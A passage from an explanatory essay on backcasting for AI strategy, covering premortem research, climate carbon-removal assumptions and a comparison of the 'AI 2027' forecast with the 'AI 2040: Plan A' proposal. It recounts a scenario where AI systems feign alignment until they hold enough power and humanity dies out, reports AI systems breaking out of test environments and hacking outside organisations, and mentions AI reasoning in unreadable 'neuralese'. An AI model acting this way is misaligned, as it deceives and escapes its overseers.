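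In the fourth experiment, the researchers also asked people when they had finished. Backward planners finished only 0.2 days later than they had predicted, compared with 1.9 days for forward planners and 1.2 for people given no instruction. Wiese and colleagues credit the more cautious predictions, but finishing earlier may also have helped. Among people who completed their projects, backward planners and those given no instruction had made similar predictions, of 2.8 and 3.0 days before the deadline. The backward planners actually finished 2.6 days before it and the others 1.8. That 0.8-day difference wasn't statistically significant, so it may be due to chance, but it accounts for most of the apparent gain in accuracy over people given no instruction.

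Anchoring could also explain the cautious predictions. Someone who begins with the deadline has that date in mind and may simply give an answer close to it. Wiese and colleagues doubt that anchoring is the whole explanation, because planning backward also changed what people wrote in their plans and how many obstacles they expected.

The difference matters a great deal for backcasting. In these experiments, most people could finish before the deadline, so predictions closer to it were more realistic. Nobody tested whether planning backward helps people discover that a deadline is impossible. In the third experiment, the researchers excluded 17 people who predicted they would finish late. The foundation chose 2035 itself. If anchoring affects its staff, they will tend to think independent inspection can be ready in about 2035, whether the realistic date is 2031 or 2050.

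In a different set of experiments, *Relative Effects of Forward and Backward Planning on Goal Pursuit* (Park, Lu and Hedgcock, 2017) found that backward planners were more motivated than forward planners, felt less time pressure and had higher expectations of reaching their goal. These findings are compatible with the other results, though they seem to conflict, because a student can expect to finish an essay later and also be surer of finishing it. The extra motivation is welcome for a student, but a foundation deciding whether to commit ten years of funding has more to lose if its confidence rises without new evidence.

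### Imagining that the plan has already failed

Backcasting workshops often ask people to imagine that the future has already arrived and to explain how it happened, as the RAND workshop did with its imaginary bestseller from 2045. Psychologists call this prospective hindsight. Its best-known use is the premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein described in 2007. A leader tells the team that its project has failed spectacularly, each person writes down reasons for the failure, and the team uses those reasons to improve the plan.

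Klein supported the technique with a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, writing that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Collins points out in *The premortem* that the study didn't show this. It compared people who imagined that an event had certainly happened with people who considered that it might happen. The first group gave about 30 per cent more reasons, but the researchers didn't assess whether the reasons were good.

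If people think of more reasons for an event when they treat it as certain, then backcasters, who treat success as certain, should think of more reasons for success. A workshop would end with a longer and more persuasive account of how the good future came about, even if none of the reasons was sound. People who have just explained an event also tend to find it more likely, for much the same reason that they find a detailed story more probable than a simple one.

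The evidence for the premortem itself is better. Collins describes an experiment in which Veinott and colleagues asked 178 students to assess a plan for locking down during a flu outbreak. Imagining that the plan had failed lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. In another experiment, Gallop and Bischoff put 101 programme managers and engineers in teams of four to six and gave them 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. A panel scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. Premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible than brainstorming teams did, and were better at finding the surprises that had occurred in the real project behind the exercise.

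Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, compared imagining failure with imagining success. They showed 53 students a plan involving a security breach at their university. Some students imagined that the plan had completely failed, some that it had completely succeeded, and the rest did an unrelated task. Compared with the unrelated task, imagining failure lowered confidence in the plan, but imagining success did not measurably raise it. This is mildly reassuring for backcasters, but with about 18 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the students had no particular reason to favor the plan.

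### What premortems don't fix

People who do a premortem may become less confident and learn less about their own mistakes. In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021) ran four studies with 2,345 people who predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves a health goal or tried to solve anagrams. Some imagined doing badly, others imagined doing well, and both groups listed reasons. Imagining failure lowered people's confidence, especially compared with imagining success. It also led them to blame more things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck.

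Luck decides many basketball games, so any one answer of this kind may be correct. But the pattern is suspicious because people attributed imagined success more to their own skill and effort. In an AI company's premortem, staff might blame a rival's early release or a slow regulator and never mention that their own managers ignore bad test results. A facilitator can counter this by asking for at least one cause within the team's control, although nobody seems to have tested whether that is enough.

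Treating failure as certain may not add much to ordinary worst-case thinking either. In *Improving Planning*, Peabody (2017) asked 72 people to evaluate a plan for an engineering task using either a premortem or a worst-case method, and found no significant difference in how many reasons and solutions they produced. But in the same thesis, 52 army cadets made fewer errors in field exercises, and took no longer, when their teams used a premortem instead of the standard military procedure.

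It is also uncertain whether simpler versions of the remedy work. Sanna and Schwarz (2004), in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, had students list three or twelve thoughts about success or failure before an exam, and reported that the effect on their optimism depended on how easily the thoughts came to mind. Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*, could not reproduce the finding that listing reasons for doing badly cures overconfidence.

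The most worrying result for anyone with a large goal is that teams who foresee problems may add precautions instead of simplifying their plans. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) studied ten teams (68 people) at the start of a year-long project. The average team thought of 17.8 reasons its game might fail and 16.7 ways to deal with them. Many of the reasons concerned excessive complexity, such as too many levels, yet few teams made their games simpler. Adding precautions instead can make a project even harder to finish. A group attached to its end state for AI could likewise respond to every objection with another agency or treaty clause.

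Gandhi and colleagues also found no difference in whether people went on to improve their chances, for example by doing more research. Finding out whether a backcasting workshop leads to action is even harder, because the actions may take ten years and some would have happened anyway. The Dutch food project ended in proposals, which illustrates why agreement at the final workshop should not be counted as a result. Researchers could usefully record what each organisation already intended to do, then return several years later and ask which decisions changed because of the exercise.

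### From essays to AI strategy

Nearly all the experiments on completion times involved individuals with small tasks and firm deadlines. Newby-Clark and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to groups, to tasks without deadlines or to elaborate scenario work like Shell's. Wiese and colleagues also leave open whether planning backward helps groups. The premortem studies include some teams of professionals, but those teams assessed plans for a torpedo or a computer game, which involve far fewer unknowns than a plan for AI in 2035.

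We can therefore learn almost nothing about AI strategy from the size of the effects. The explanation for them may carry over, but that depends partly on how much control the planners have. Newby-Clark and colleagues contrast their results with older studies in which people imagined Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 election, or explained why their job search might go badly. In those studies, imagining an unwelcome outcome did change people's forecasts. The researchers suggest that people dismiss problems with an essay because they believe they can overcome them, which few people believe about an election result.

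If that is right, an AI company will be most prone to this error when it plans its own safety work, where its staff feel in control. A small charity thinking about a treaty between the United States and China may take the bad scenarios seriously, but its staff could still be too optimistic about the treaty for other reasons, such as spending all their time with people who support it.

People usually imagine distant tasks in a simpler and more idealised way, so Wiese and colleagues suspect that planning backward could help most with these. But they also cite evidence that breaking a task into parts helps less when the task is far away. Nobody knows which effect is stronger over ten years.

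Wiese and colleagues report that basing predictions on a reference class of past projects has reduced delays and cost overruns in large construction. The foundation could use this remedy for its legislation and training programme, but hardly for inspecting systems that may be more capable than the inspectors.

### How carbon removal became a planning assumption

In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments committed to holding global warming well below 2°C. Much of the research on how to do this used integrated assessment models, which are computer models of the economy, energy, land use and the climate combined. A modeller can produce a quantitative normative scenario by setting a temperature limit and having the software calculate the cheapest way to meet it over the century.

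Warming depends largely on the total amount of carbon dioxide that people emit, so a temperature limit sets a budget for emissions. If the budget is 1,000 billion tonnes and the world emits 40 billion a year, it lasts 25 years. Countries can stay within the budget by cutting emissions very quickly, or they can exceed it and remove carbon dioxide from the air later. For this removal, most models relied on bioenergy with carbon capture and storage, in which farmers grow plants that absorb carbon dioxide, power stations burn them, and operators capture the gas and bury it.

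Removal decades from now also looks cheap in a model that discounts future costs. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, spending $200 to remove a tonne in sixty years counts as about $11 today. The software will therefore select removal over a $20 cut this year, provided the modeller has assumed that the technology will exist.

Kevin Anderson, a climate scientist at the University of Manchester, examined what this had done to the scenarios behind the official advice. Anderson (2015), in *Duality in climate science*, covered 400 scenarios with at least an even chance of staying below 2°C:

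| Chance of staying below 2°C | Scenarios | With large-scale carbon removal | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 per cent or better | 113 | 107 (95%) | 6 |
| 50 to 66 per cent | 287 | 237 (83%) | 50 |
| Total | 400 | 344 (86%) | 56 |

The 56 scenarios without carbon removal assumed that strict global action had begun, or that emissions had peaked, in about 2010. Neither had happened by 2015. Anderson concluded that scenarios that looked acceptable depended on speculative technology or on changing the past.

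*Risks of relying on tomorrow's 'negative emissions' to guide today's mitigation action*, a 2016 working paper from the Stockholm Environment Institute, notes that many climate pathways assumed the removal of up to 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or about 25 years of emissions at 40 billion tonnes a year. It warns that societies following such pathways could do too little now and be unable to undo the damage later. It concludes that removing much smaller amounts might be manageable, mostly by restoring ecosystems and replanting forests.

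Readers could easily miss how much a scenario depended on removing carbon dioxide. Anderson and Peters (2016) observe in *The Trouble with Negative Emissions* that modellers usually reported net emissions. If the world emits 15 billion tonnes in a year and removes 10 billion, the graph shows 5 billion, and a reader may think that nearly all power stations and cars have become clean.

Some people who worked with the models were also uneasy. In 2014, Fuss, Canadell and colleagues called the technology unproven in *Betting on negative emissions* and said that its wide use in scenarios might become "a dangerous distraction". Anderson and Peters supported research on it but thought governments should plan as if it would not work at scale. Magill (2016) quotes them calling it "an unjust and high-stakes gamble", because people who rely on future removal pass the risk to their descendants instead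 of bearing the cost of a strict policy that cuts emissions now.

In a reply, supporters of carbon removal compared it to a life preserver and the planet to a drowning person, according to Geoengineering Monitor's *Responses to: The Trouble with Negative Emissions* (2016). They argued that a rescuer should throw the life preserver even without being sure that it will work. This is a good argument for developing the technology, but it doesn't justify emitting more carbon because the technology may be available later, which is what worried the critics.

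Modellers have a stronger defence, which is that policymakers need to know that including carbon removal lowers the calculated cost of meeting a target, allows emissions to peak later and brings stricter targets within reach. It is also useful for governments to know when a model finds no route to 2°C without either removal or very early action, and they would not have learned this if modellers had left removal out. But the critics were right that "we can meet the target if this technology works at enormous scale" later became "we can meet the target", which is a much more comfortable basis for a policy.

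### Where the difficulty goes

The problem with the climate scenarios came from the structure of the calculation. The planning fallacy can't explain it, because software isn't prone to optimism. A backcaster who meets an obstacle keeps the ending and has to change another assumption, usually the one with the least evidence behind it. Modellers in 2015 had good data on how long power stations last and how quickly countries had replaced them, but almost no data on how much carbon dioxide people could bury in 2070, so that figure could be raised until the budget balanced.

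AI backcasts contain several assumptions like this. In the foundation's plan, legislators need about two years and inspectors need several years of training, and both estimates can be compared with past laws and training programmes. There is no comparable record for AI systems that test other AI systems. If the inspectors can't keep up, the easiest way to keep the 2035 target is to assume that AI will do most of their work from 2031. That may well turn out to be true, but the foundation would have got the year 2031 by counting back from its target, without any evidence about AI testing.

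Other candidates are a method for detecting every secret data centre, automated research that solves alignment in time, and a frightening accident that persuades governments to cooperate but does no lasting harm. A writer can assume any of these in a single sentence and so skip over a large amount of difficulty.

A backcaster can look for the assumption by planning for a harder version of the goal. Suppose the foundation moves its target from 2035 to 2032. If the dates for legislation and training hardly change and only the AI testers arrive earlier, the plan depends on those testers. The staff can then remove the testers from the plan and see whether any route to the goal remains. If none does, they know that the goal requires AI testers, but not whether it is feasible.

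More backcasts won't necessarily expose the problem. Of the hundreds of scenarios in 2015 that limited warming to 2°C, 344 relied on the same unproven kind of technology, so their number could have given a reader false reassurance. Similarly, if ten AI safety groups each publish a route to a secure future, and all ten routes depend on AI systems solving alignment by 2032, their agreement isn't evidence that AI systems will do so.

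## How the risks differ when one group writes both kinds

The AI Futures Project, a small American research group, published a long prediction about AI, *AI 2027*, in April 2025 and a long plan for it, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. The two share four authors: Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland, Romeo Dean and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the group. They brought much the same beliefs about AI to both texts, so comparing the two shows the effect of writing toward a goal better than comparing texts by different groups would.

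Both texts are about superintelligence, which Kokotajlo defines as AI that is better than the best humans at everything, as well as faster and cheaper. The main danger in both is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation builds the next one more quickly.

### A prediction with two endings

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tried to describe the most likely course of events. They wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then kept working out what would probably follow until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and repeated the process. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

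In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds the most capable systems, and China steals one of them in early 2027. Later that year, OpenBrain is using a system called Agent-4 to do its research 50 times faster. Nobody at the company is sure that Agent-4 is aligned, and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. OpenBrain may lose control of Agent-4 if it keeps going, but it may lose the race if it shuts the system down.

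The team wrote the first ending without aiming for any particular outcome. In it, OpenBrain presses on, and its systems pretend to be aligned until people have given them so much power that they no longer need to pretend. Humanity then dies out. The team wrote a second branch from roughly the same premises because it also wanted to show a more hopeful ending. In that branch, OpenBrain slows down and goes back to safer systems.

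The hopeful branch is partly normative, since the authors chose the kind of ending they wanted before they knew how the story would reach it. They did not recommend the branch, though. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls it "more like a hail mary pass" than a strategy, meant to show that a good outcome was possible in theory.

When the team introduced its plan in 2026, it described the two endings of *AI 2027* as "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power". The team now counted the hopeful ending as a disaster to avoid, because it leaves a handful of people in charge of the only superintelligent systems. The team may have thought so all along. But someone who recommends a future has to defend it, and can't simply stop at the better of two likely outcomes as a forecaster can.

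### A plan that is also a forecast

AI Futures Project describes *AI 2040* as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". The group recommends that governments adopt Plan A and predicts what would happen if they did. In Börjeson and colleagues' terms, *AI 2040* is a transforming scenario followed by a long what-if forecast.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and did a smaller share of the writing for the plan, explains the rule behind the story in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States makes only good choices, while every other country follows its own interests and cheats when cheating pays. The main events are:

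- In 2027 and 2028, Congress passes a modest transparency law, and AI dominates the presidential election.
- In 2029, the United States and China agree not to race to superintelligence.
- In the early 2030s, companies train more capable systems under a ceiling that both governments raise together.
- In the mid-2030s, they pause at systems as good as the best human experts, and use these systems to work on alignment.
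- In 2040, people hand some powers of government to aligned AI systems, and superintelligence follows. Without the deal it would have arrived in 2030.

The deal depends on controlling chips. Only a few companies can design or make the chips that advanced AI needs, so the two governments take joint control of the supply. They also trace existing chips through customer records and the heavy power use of large data centres, and the team estimates that this would find 98.5 per cent of them. The chips then go to licensed data centres, where each country's inspectors can see what the other is doing.

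Companies must publish all their AI research and training, a rule the team calls total research transparency. Data centres that only serve customers stay private, and slow connections between their chips make them very inefficient for training. Publishing the research makes it easier to catch cheats and lets outside scientists study alignment. It also lets other companies and countries catch up, so that no single company or president controls the best systems.

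The economy would still change rapidly during the pause. In their introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that the economy grows by about 85 per cent in a year in the early 2030s and that only 8 per cent of Americans still have jobs by 2036 or 2037. The rest live on a "citizen's dividend", which Alexander puts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for a steep fall in prices.

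Finally, the plan includes a fail-safe called mutually assured compute destruction ("compute" is computing power). Either government can trigger kill switches in the data centres built under the deal. As a cruder safeguard, the United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, where the other side can easily seize them. If the deal breaks down, each country should have roughly as much computing power as it had when the deal began.

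The authors compare Plan A with four other choices that an American president might make:

| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| D | Races as fast as it can, which is the default |
| C | Slows down by a few months, but keeps its lead over China |
| B | Slows down, and holds China back with export controls, sabotage or even military strikes |
| A | Makes a deal with China to develop AI slowly and openly |
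| S | Makes a deal to shut down advanced AI development |

The group does not expect governments to adopt Plan A. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that individual authors put the chance of Plan A at 3 to 15 per cent, and that the team gives the deal about a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Even at 15 per cent, the chance that governments adopt the plan and the deal stays in good shape for ten years is only about 8 per cent (0.15 × 0.52). Rodriguez and Cox give 5 to 20 per cent for Plan A "or something like it", and add that Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even under Plan A.

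In July 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their testing environments and hacked outside organisations. In an August interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo said he had since raised his estimate for Plan A from 15 to 18 per cent and cut his estimate for Plan D from 30 to 20 per cent. He was also encouraged by a petition from about 1,000 AI company employees who wanted governments to be able to slow AI development.

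### The technology that had to come first

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes a mistake the team made in a plan it was still writing. The team wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had a "superhuman coder", an AI system that outperforms the best human programmers. It then realised that a robust agreement would be much harder to reach without verification, and that much of the technology needed for verification did not exist.

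The writers went back and added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" earlier in the story, named after the American crash programme for COVID-19 vaccines. They report that writing out the plan made the story more consistent and "changed our current policy priorities".

The change sets a deadline for work on verification. Alexander says the technology would take one to two years to prepare, so work has to start by 2027 or 2028 for a deal in 2029. The technology also looks cheap by the industry's standards. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that the technology would add between 0.1 and 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. Kokotajlo now encourages engineers to build the devices, and Alexander has recommended grants for organisations working on them.

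The same technology was missing from the world of *AI 2027*, but the scenario didn't need it. Two countries that can't check on each other are more likely to race, which is what *AI 2027* predicted. A missing technology can make a predicted disaster more convincing, but somebody has to develop it before a plan that depends on it can work.

This is the team's own account, from an article recommending its method. The idea of verification also wasn't new, since Hobbhahn and colleagues had already listed monitoring of computing power among the things that would help the United States and China cooperate. Writing the plan led one group to give a known need higher priority and set a date for it. But this doesn't seem to have been luck. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the team says it often wrote up ideas that seemed good, then found that they contradicted another part of the plan.

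However, writing the plan did not expose every missing step. In the finished story, almost nothing important happens inside the United States until the deal with China. When Lawfare asked Kokotajlo which criticism had persuaded him, he named this omission. He now thinks serious domestic regulation should come first, because it may be easier to pass and would make a deal with China more likely. A president could in principle start with China, so the story contained no contradiction to reveal the problem. Checking for contradictions can rule out an unworkable plan without revealing that another plan would be easier.

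### Which risks got more attention

A rough measure of how much attention a scenario gives a risk is whether the risk drives the story and whether it has a supplement, a separate document that goes into detail. *AI 2040* has seventeen supplements, and *AI 2027* has five, on timelines, computing power, the speed of an AI take-off, the goals of AI systems, and security.

| Risk | *AI 2027* | *AI 2040: Plan A* |
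|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Decides the extinction ending; supplement on AI goals | First on the team's list of problems; supplements on alignment and on how fast to raise capabilities |
| Race dynamics | Drive the story | The reason for the deal; supplement comparing the five plans |
| Concentration of power | Result of the slowdown ending; no supplement | Second on the list of problems; supplement on transparency |
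| Theft of models | Important event in the story; supplement on security | Supplement on security; fewer research secrets left to steal |
| Covert projects | Minor; no supplement | Own supplement |
| Failed verification | Minor; no supplement | Own supplement |
| Decay of the deal | No deal until the endings; no supplement | Own supplement |
| Economic upheaval | In the background; no supplement | Dividend and limits on growth; three supplements on economics |

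Covert projects, failed verification and decay of the deal changed the most. Both endings of *AI 2027* include a deal between the two countries, but AI systems negotiate it after becoming superintelligent. In Plan A, people have to maintain a deal for about a decade, so they must worry about anything that could weaken it or help someone evade it.

Plan A also introduces the danger of waiting too long, whereas in *AI 2027* the main danger of going slowly was that somebody else would go faster. Alexander gives three reasons not to delay for fifty years. The deal might fall apart, as New START did. Russia suspended that nuclear treaty with the United States in 2023, and it expired in 2026. A country could also use the 1.5 per cent of chips that inspectors never found to build a dangerous system in secret, though the team calculates that this would take more than ten years. Finally, as hardware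 and algorithms improve, a university might eventually be able to train a system that now requires a data centre the size of a city.

Economic upheaval gets more space in Plan A for a different reason. Humans there spend years alongside AI systems that can do almost any job, so somebody has to decide what everyone will live on. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives so soon after AI systems automate research that unemployment hardly has time to become the main problem.

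Misalignment is prominent in both texts, though a hurried reader of the plan's website might not realize it. The site's menu lists covert projects and verification first under "Plan A Policies", and puts the alignment roadmap near the bottom under "Speculative Analysis". Kokotajlo still ranks loss of control first, ahead of concentration of power, a third world war, job losses and terrorists with biological weapons. Planners can describe how to count chips much more precisely than how to align a superintelligence, so the more tractable problems take up more of the plan.

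### Other explanations for the difference

A table like this can't isolate the effect of having a goal. The plan has more than three times as many supplements as *AI 2027*, so nearly every risk would have gained space anyway. The group could also learn from another fifteen months of AI progress and criticism of *AI 2027*. Alexander was no longer a listed author, and Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt had joined.

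The two texts aren't independent either. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the team started from a list of problems with building superintelligence and designed the plan to solve them in order of importance. Much of that list matches the dangers in *AI 2027*, so the prediction influenced the goal. A group that set a goal without first writing a prediction might have worried about different things.

Because *AI 2027* is predictive, the comparison also provides little evidence about exploratory scenarios. An exploratory set can include a treaty even if nobody wants one. In the British Augmented Growth scenario, for example, countries cheat on the agreed safety standards. Cheating may therefore get attention whenever a scenario contains an agreement, whether or not the scenario is normative. Plan A's more distinctive effect was on preparation, since writing it meant working out what would catch the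 cheats, how long that would take to build and who should start.

*AI 2027* also has a hopeful ending, with the same authors, date and premises as the extinction ending. The authors wrote it because they wanted things to turn out better, yet it did not lead them to a crash programme for verification. Wanting a good ending may matter less than having to recommend the steps towards it, but this is only a guess, since there is just one example of each and no random assignment.

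### Too many unlikely steps

Mowshowitz collected dozens of reactions to Plan A. One came from Marius Hobbhahn, who had helped write the six earlier stories of success with AI. His first thought was that "too many low probability things have to go right". He then decided that this showed how hard the problem was, and that the plan was the best anyone had produced.

Mowshowitz replies to this kind of objection that any detailed future contains unlikely events, including the one that will actually happen. This is true, but it defends a forecast better than a plan, because people who follow a plan need its steps to work. Greenblatt's defence is stronger. He thinks the plan is fairly robust to partial or poor implementation, and that verification and very strong transparency would help a lot even without the rest. If he is right, the chance of the whole story coming true matters much less than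 the value of its parts.

Friedman objects that the AI Futures Project can't claim to have stress-tested a policy if it assumes the political change the policy depends on. The project did test the Chinese side, by asking at each step whether China would gain by cheating, but it assumed the American side would act wisely. A reader of the project's launch post pointed out one consequence. If AI becomes the main issue in an election and voters dislike AI companies, a president might take the companies over, and the plan doesn't deal with this. Kokotajlo responds to doubts about politics by saying it is still worth recommending what would be good, even to people who probably won't listen. That is a reasonable case for publishing the plan, but it doesn't answer Friedman's objection.

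Others doubt that China would agree. Two commentators argued that the United States would only sign a deal that preserved American superiority, and that China would never sign such a deal. The plan does narrow the gap over time, which may make it more acceptable to China but less acceptable to Congress. Mowshowitz concedes that there might be no terms both sides would accept, but points out that many peace treaties looked impossible before they were signed.

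### Descriptions and recommendations

Richard Ngo, whom the team consulted on the plan, calls it an optimistic forecast and complains that readers can't tell which parts the authors want and which they included for realism. For example, Ngo would prefer a much slower handover of power to AI systems than the plan's 2040 handover. Mowshowitz says the authors would too, so a reader who took the date as their recommendation would be wrong.

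Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, makes a similar complaint and adds that it isn't hard to design a scenario that favours a particular outcome. The team admits that it wishes it had separated description from recommendation better, and says it wrote a supplement on its assumptions partly for this reason. But it insists that a coherent scenario is very difficult to design. Both claims can be true. The team had to drop some ideas to keep its scenario coherent, as in the verification episode. But authors can also restore coherence by changing an assumption that nobody can check, as climate modellers did with carbon removal.

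Krier's most serious objection is that the plan gives states the means for deep repression. He thinks its verification system can catch a country breaking the deal but can't prevent a government from abusing its powers. The team answers that the American government can already see into data centres and block the release of models. It adds that publishing the research would let everyone else see it too, and would expose a regulator that treated one company more harshly than another.

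That answer works well for secret research but less well for the plan's other powers, which include a ban on open-weight models, international limits on robots and economic growth, and inspections that future governments could expand. Someone who ranks state surveillance among the worst risks of AI will find much less about it here than about rogue AI systems and powerful companies.

### If AI progress is slow

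All five plans are responses to the same forecast, that superintelligence is coming soon unless somebody stops it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, observes that the authors and their critics hold incompatible views about this forecast. He is unsure who is right, but he would side with the critics if he were sure that AI was a normal technology, and would be closer to the authors if he were sure that superintelligence was due in 2030.

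Alexander addresses the possibility of slow progress in one sentence, writing that if the 2040s bring only a few impressive inventions, he is wrong about everything and "none of this really matters one way or the other". But it would matter a good deal, because under Plan A governments would have taken control of the chip supply, forced companies to give up trade secrets and put much of their computing power within reach of a rival to prevent something that wasn't about to happen. Mowshowitz, who expects superintelligence soon, accepts that adopting Plan A would be "a very large mistake" if superintelligence was never coming before 2050.

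An exploratory set would probably have made this gap obvious, because people who build such sets usually vary the speed of progress, as the British team did. The AI Futures Project varies the date instead. It had already used 2027, so for the plan it chose 2030, Larsen's median estimate (the year by which he thought superintelligence was as likely as not to arrive). Kokotajlo's own median has moved between 2027 and 2030, and was about 2028 in August 2026. Varying the date tests whether a plan can cope with a delay of a few years, but not whether it makes sense if an intelligence explosion never happens.

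Buterin suggests that the two sides agree in advance on signs that would settle the matter, such as unemployment above 25 per cent, and accept a slowdown if enough of them appear. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, since people have ignored many earlier warning signs.

A milder criticism is that AI will progress quickly but the economy will respond slowly. Krier doubts that real growth will reach 50 per cent in 2032, because robots also have to be reliable, legal and fitted into organisations. Mowshowitz also finds the economic forecasts too optimistic, but thinks the main recommendations would still make sense if growth were much slower. That seems right for chip control and verification, but it is less clear for the dividend, which depends on the enormous output the authors expect.

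### A longer pause

Nate Soares of MIRI calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but doubts it would work. He expects people who work on alignment with the help of AI systems to settle on wrong answers and continue anyway. He prefers Plan S, the shutdown, and hopes that trying Plan A would produce enough alarming evidence for governments to switch.

The authors are sympathetic to Plan S, but think governments would be harder to persuade and the agreement less stable. Under Plan A, everyone gets richer while they wait, which gives them a reason to keep the deal. Kokotajlo adds that the pause in the mid-2030s can continue indefinitely if researchers haven't solved alignment. He thinks ten years would probably be too short for humans working alone, but that a billion fast, aligned AI researchers could plausibly solve the problem in a few years.

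The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether AI systems at the level of top experts can do trustworthy alignment research, and how long a deal can last. Neither side has much evidence on the first point. On the second, the team itself estimates a 48 per cent chance of serious trouble within ten years, which makes any longer pause look difficult. It also means Plan A needs a good fallback in case the deal fails.

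### The problem of dry tinder

In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson, who studies AI take-off at the research organisation Forethought, compares the plan to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood. Under the plan, a deal holds back software while companies keep building data centres. The world has about 100 times as much computing power by 2033 as at the start, and about 10,000 times as much by 2040. If the deal then breaks down, the intelligence explosion could be far faster than if nobody had made the deal.

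Davidson uses the team's estimate that ten times more computing power makes the explosion about five times faster. Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a lower estimate, about three times faster. The table shows how long the explosion would last under each estimate if it would originally have taken a year.

| Speed-up for each tenfold increase in computing power | If the deal fails in 2033 | If the deal fails in 2040 |
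|---|---|---|
| 5 times | About 15 days (25 times faster) | About 14 hours (625 times faster) |
| 3 times | About 41 days (9 times faster) | About 4.5 days (81 times faster) |

The shortest times are hard to believe, because some experiments take a week however many chips are available. But even 41 days would leave governments very little time to react. A company or country that cheated could also gain an instant advantage by using all the published techniques that regulators had banned as too dangerous. Many companies and countries would have caught up by then, so more of them would be able to cheat.

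The authors knew about this problem, partly because Davidson had raised it when he read a draft, and the fail-safe is their answer. Davidson sees three difficulties with it. Inspectors might take days to notice a violation, and the explosion could be over by then. The cheating country might disable the kill switches or send troops to defend its data centres. He worries most about the third difficulty, that the other government might decide not to act.

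Nuclear deterrence keeps the peace because each country holds back for fear of retaliation. Under Plan A, a government that discovers cheating has to attack, knowing it will lose its own data centres in return. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the other side could quickly rebuild, so it would be choosing to wreck most of both economies. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval. But governments would then have to trust these systems with an enormous attack, perhaps years before anyone had shown them to be trustworthy.

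Davidson's alternative is to ban new data centres and chip factories and let capabilities grow slowly through better software. This would leave less hardware to fuel a sudden jump in capabilities, but software improvements leak to secret projects more easily than hardware does. They may also rely on "neuralese", in which an AI system reasons in strings of numbers that people can't read instead of in words. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer and suspects that the authors aren't either. He would start with software because governments could easily allow more data centres later but would find it very hard to destroy existing ones.

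Davidson also worries about who would win if the deal failed. The United States has about ten times as much computing power as China when the deal begins, but less than twice as much by 2040. If neither side used the fail-safe, China would be in a much better position to win a race than it is today, and he thinks that could end in a global dictatorship. He is still sympathetic to Plan A overall, and expects it to reduce the risk of an AI takeover much more than it increases the risk of Chinese dominance.

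The plan itself creates these dangers, so they could not have appeared in this form in *AI 2027*. Planners who add a measure to remove one risk also have to ask what will happen if it fails halfway. Here, a critic outside the team pressed that question hardest.

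## Turning scenarios into a ranked list of safety work

Someone who has finished a set of scenarios or a backcast still has to decide what to fund. The AI Futures Project gave verification technology higher priority after working on *AI 2040*. A ministry that read the British scenarios might prefer to help workers who lose their jobs. The two could disagree without either being mistaken, because several reasonable ranking rules produce different results.

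Suppose the charitable foundation can fund only one of three programmes: alignment research, insurance for workers who lose their jobs to AI, or technology for verifying an agreement on AI development. Its staff score on a common scale how much good each programme would do in three futures, and estimate how likely each future is.

| | Slow progress | Continued progress | Take-off |
|---|---|---|---|
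| Probability | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Alignment research | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Labour insurance | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Verification technology | 0 | 3 | 8 |

### Expected benefit

To find a programme's expected benefit, the staff multiply its benefit in each future by the probability of that future, then add up the results:

Expected benefit = sum over all futures of (probability × benefit)

For labour insurance, this is 0.3 × 4 + 0.5 × 8 + 0.2 × 1 = 5.4. Alignment research gets 4.1 and verification technology 3.1. Labour insurance ranks first because it scores highest in the two futures with a combined probability of 80 per cent.

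The rule needs probabilities, which exploratory scenarios usually lack. Giving each future the same weight doesn't solve the problem, because whoever decides how many scenarios of each kind to include would then in effect be choosing the programme. With a third each, alignment research wins by 4.7 to 4.3 over labour insurance. But if the foundation used five equally weighted futures in the same proportions as the 2026 British set (two slow, two continued, one take-off), labour insurance would win by 5.0 to 3.8.

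A better approach is to find out how far the probabilities can move before the ranking changes. If the probabilities of slow and continued progress stay in the same ratio, alignment research overtakes labour insurance once the probability of a take-off passes about 31 per cent. The staff therefore only need to agree on whether the probability of a take-off is above or below that level.

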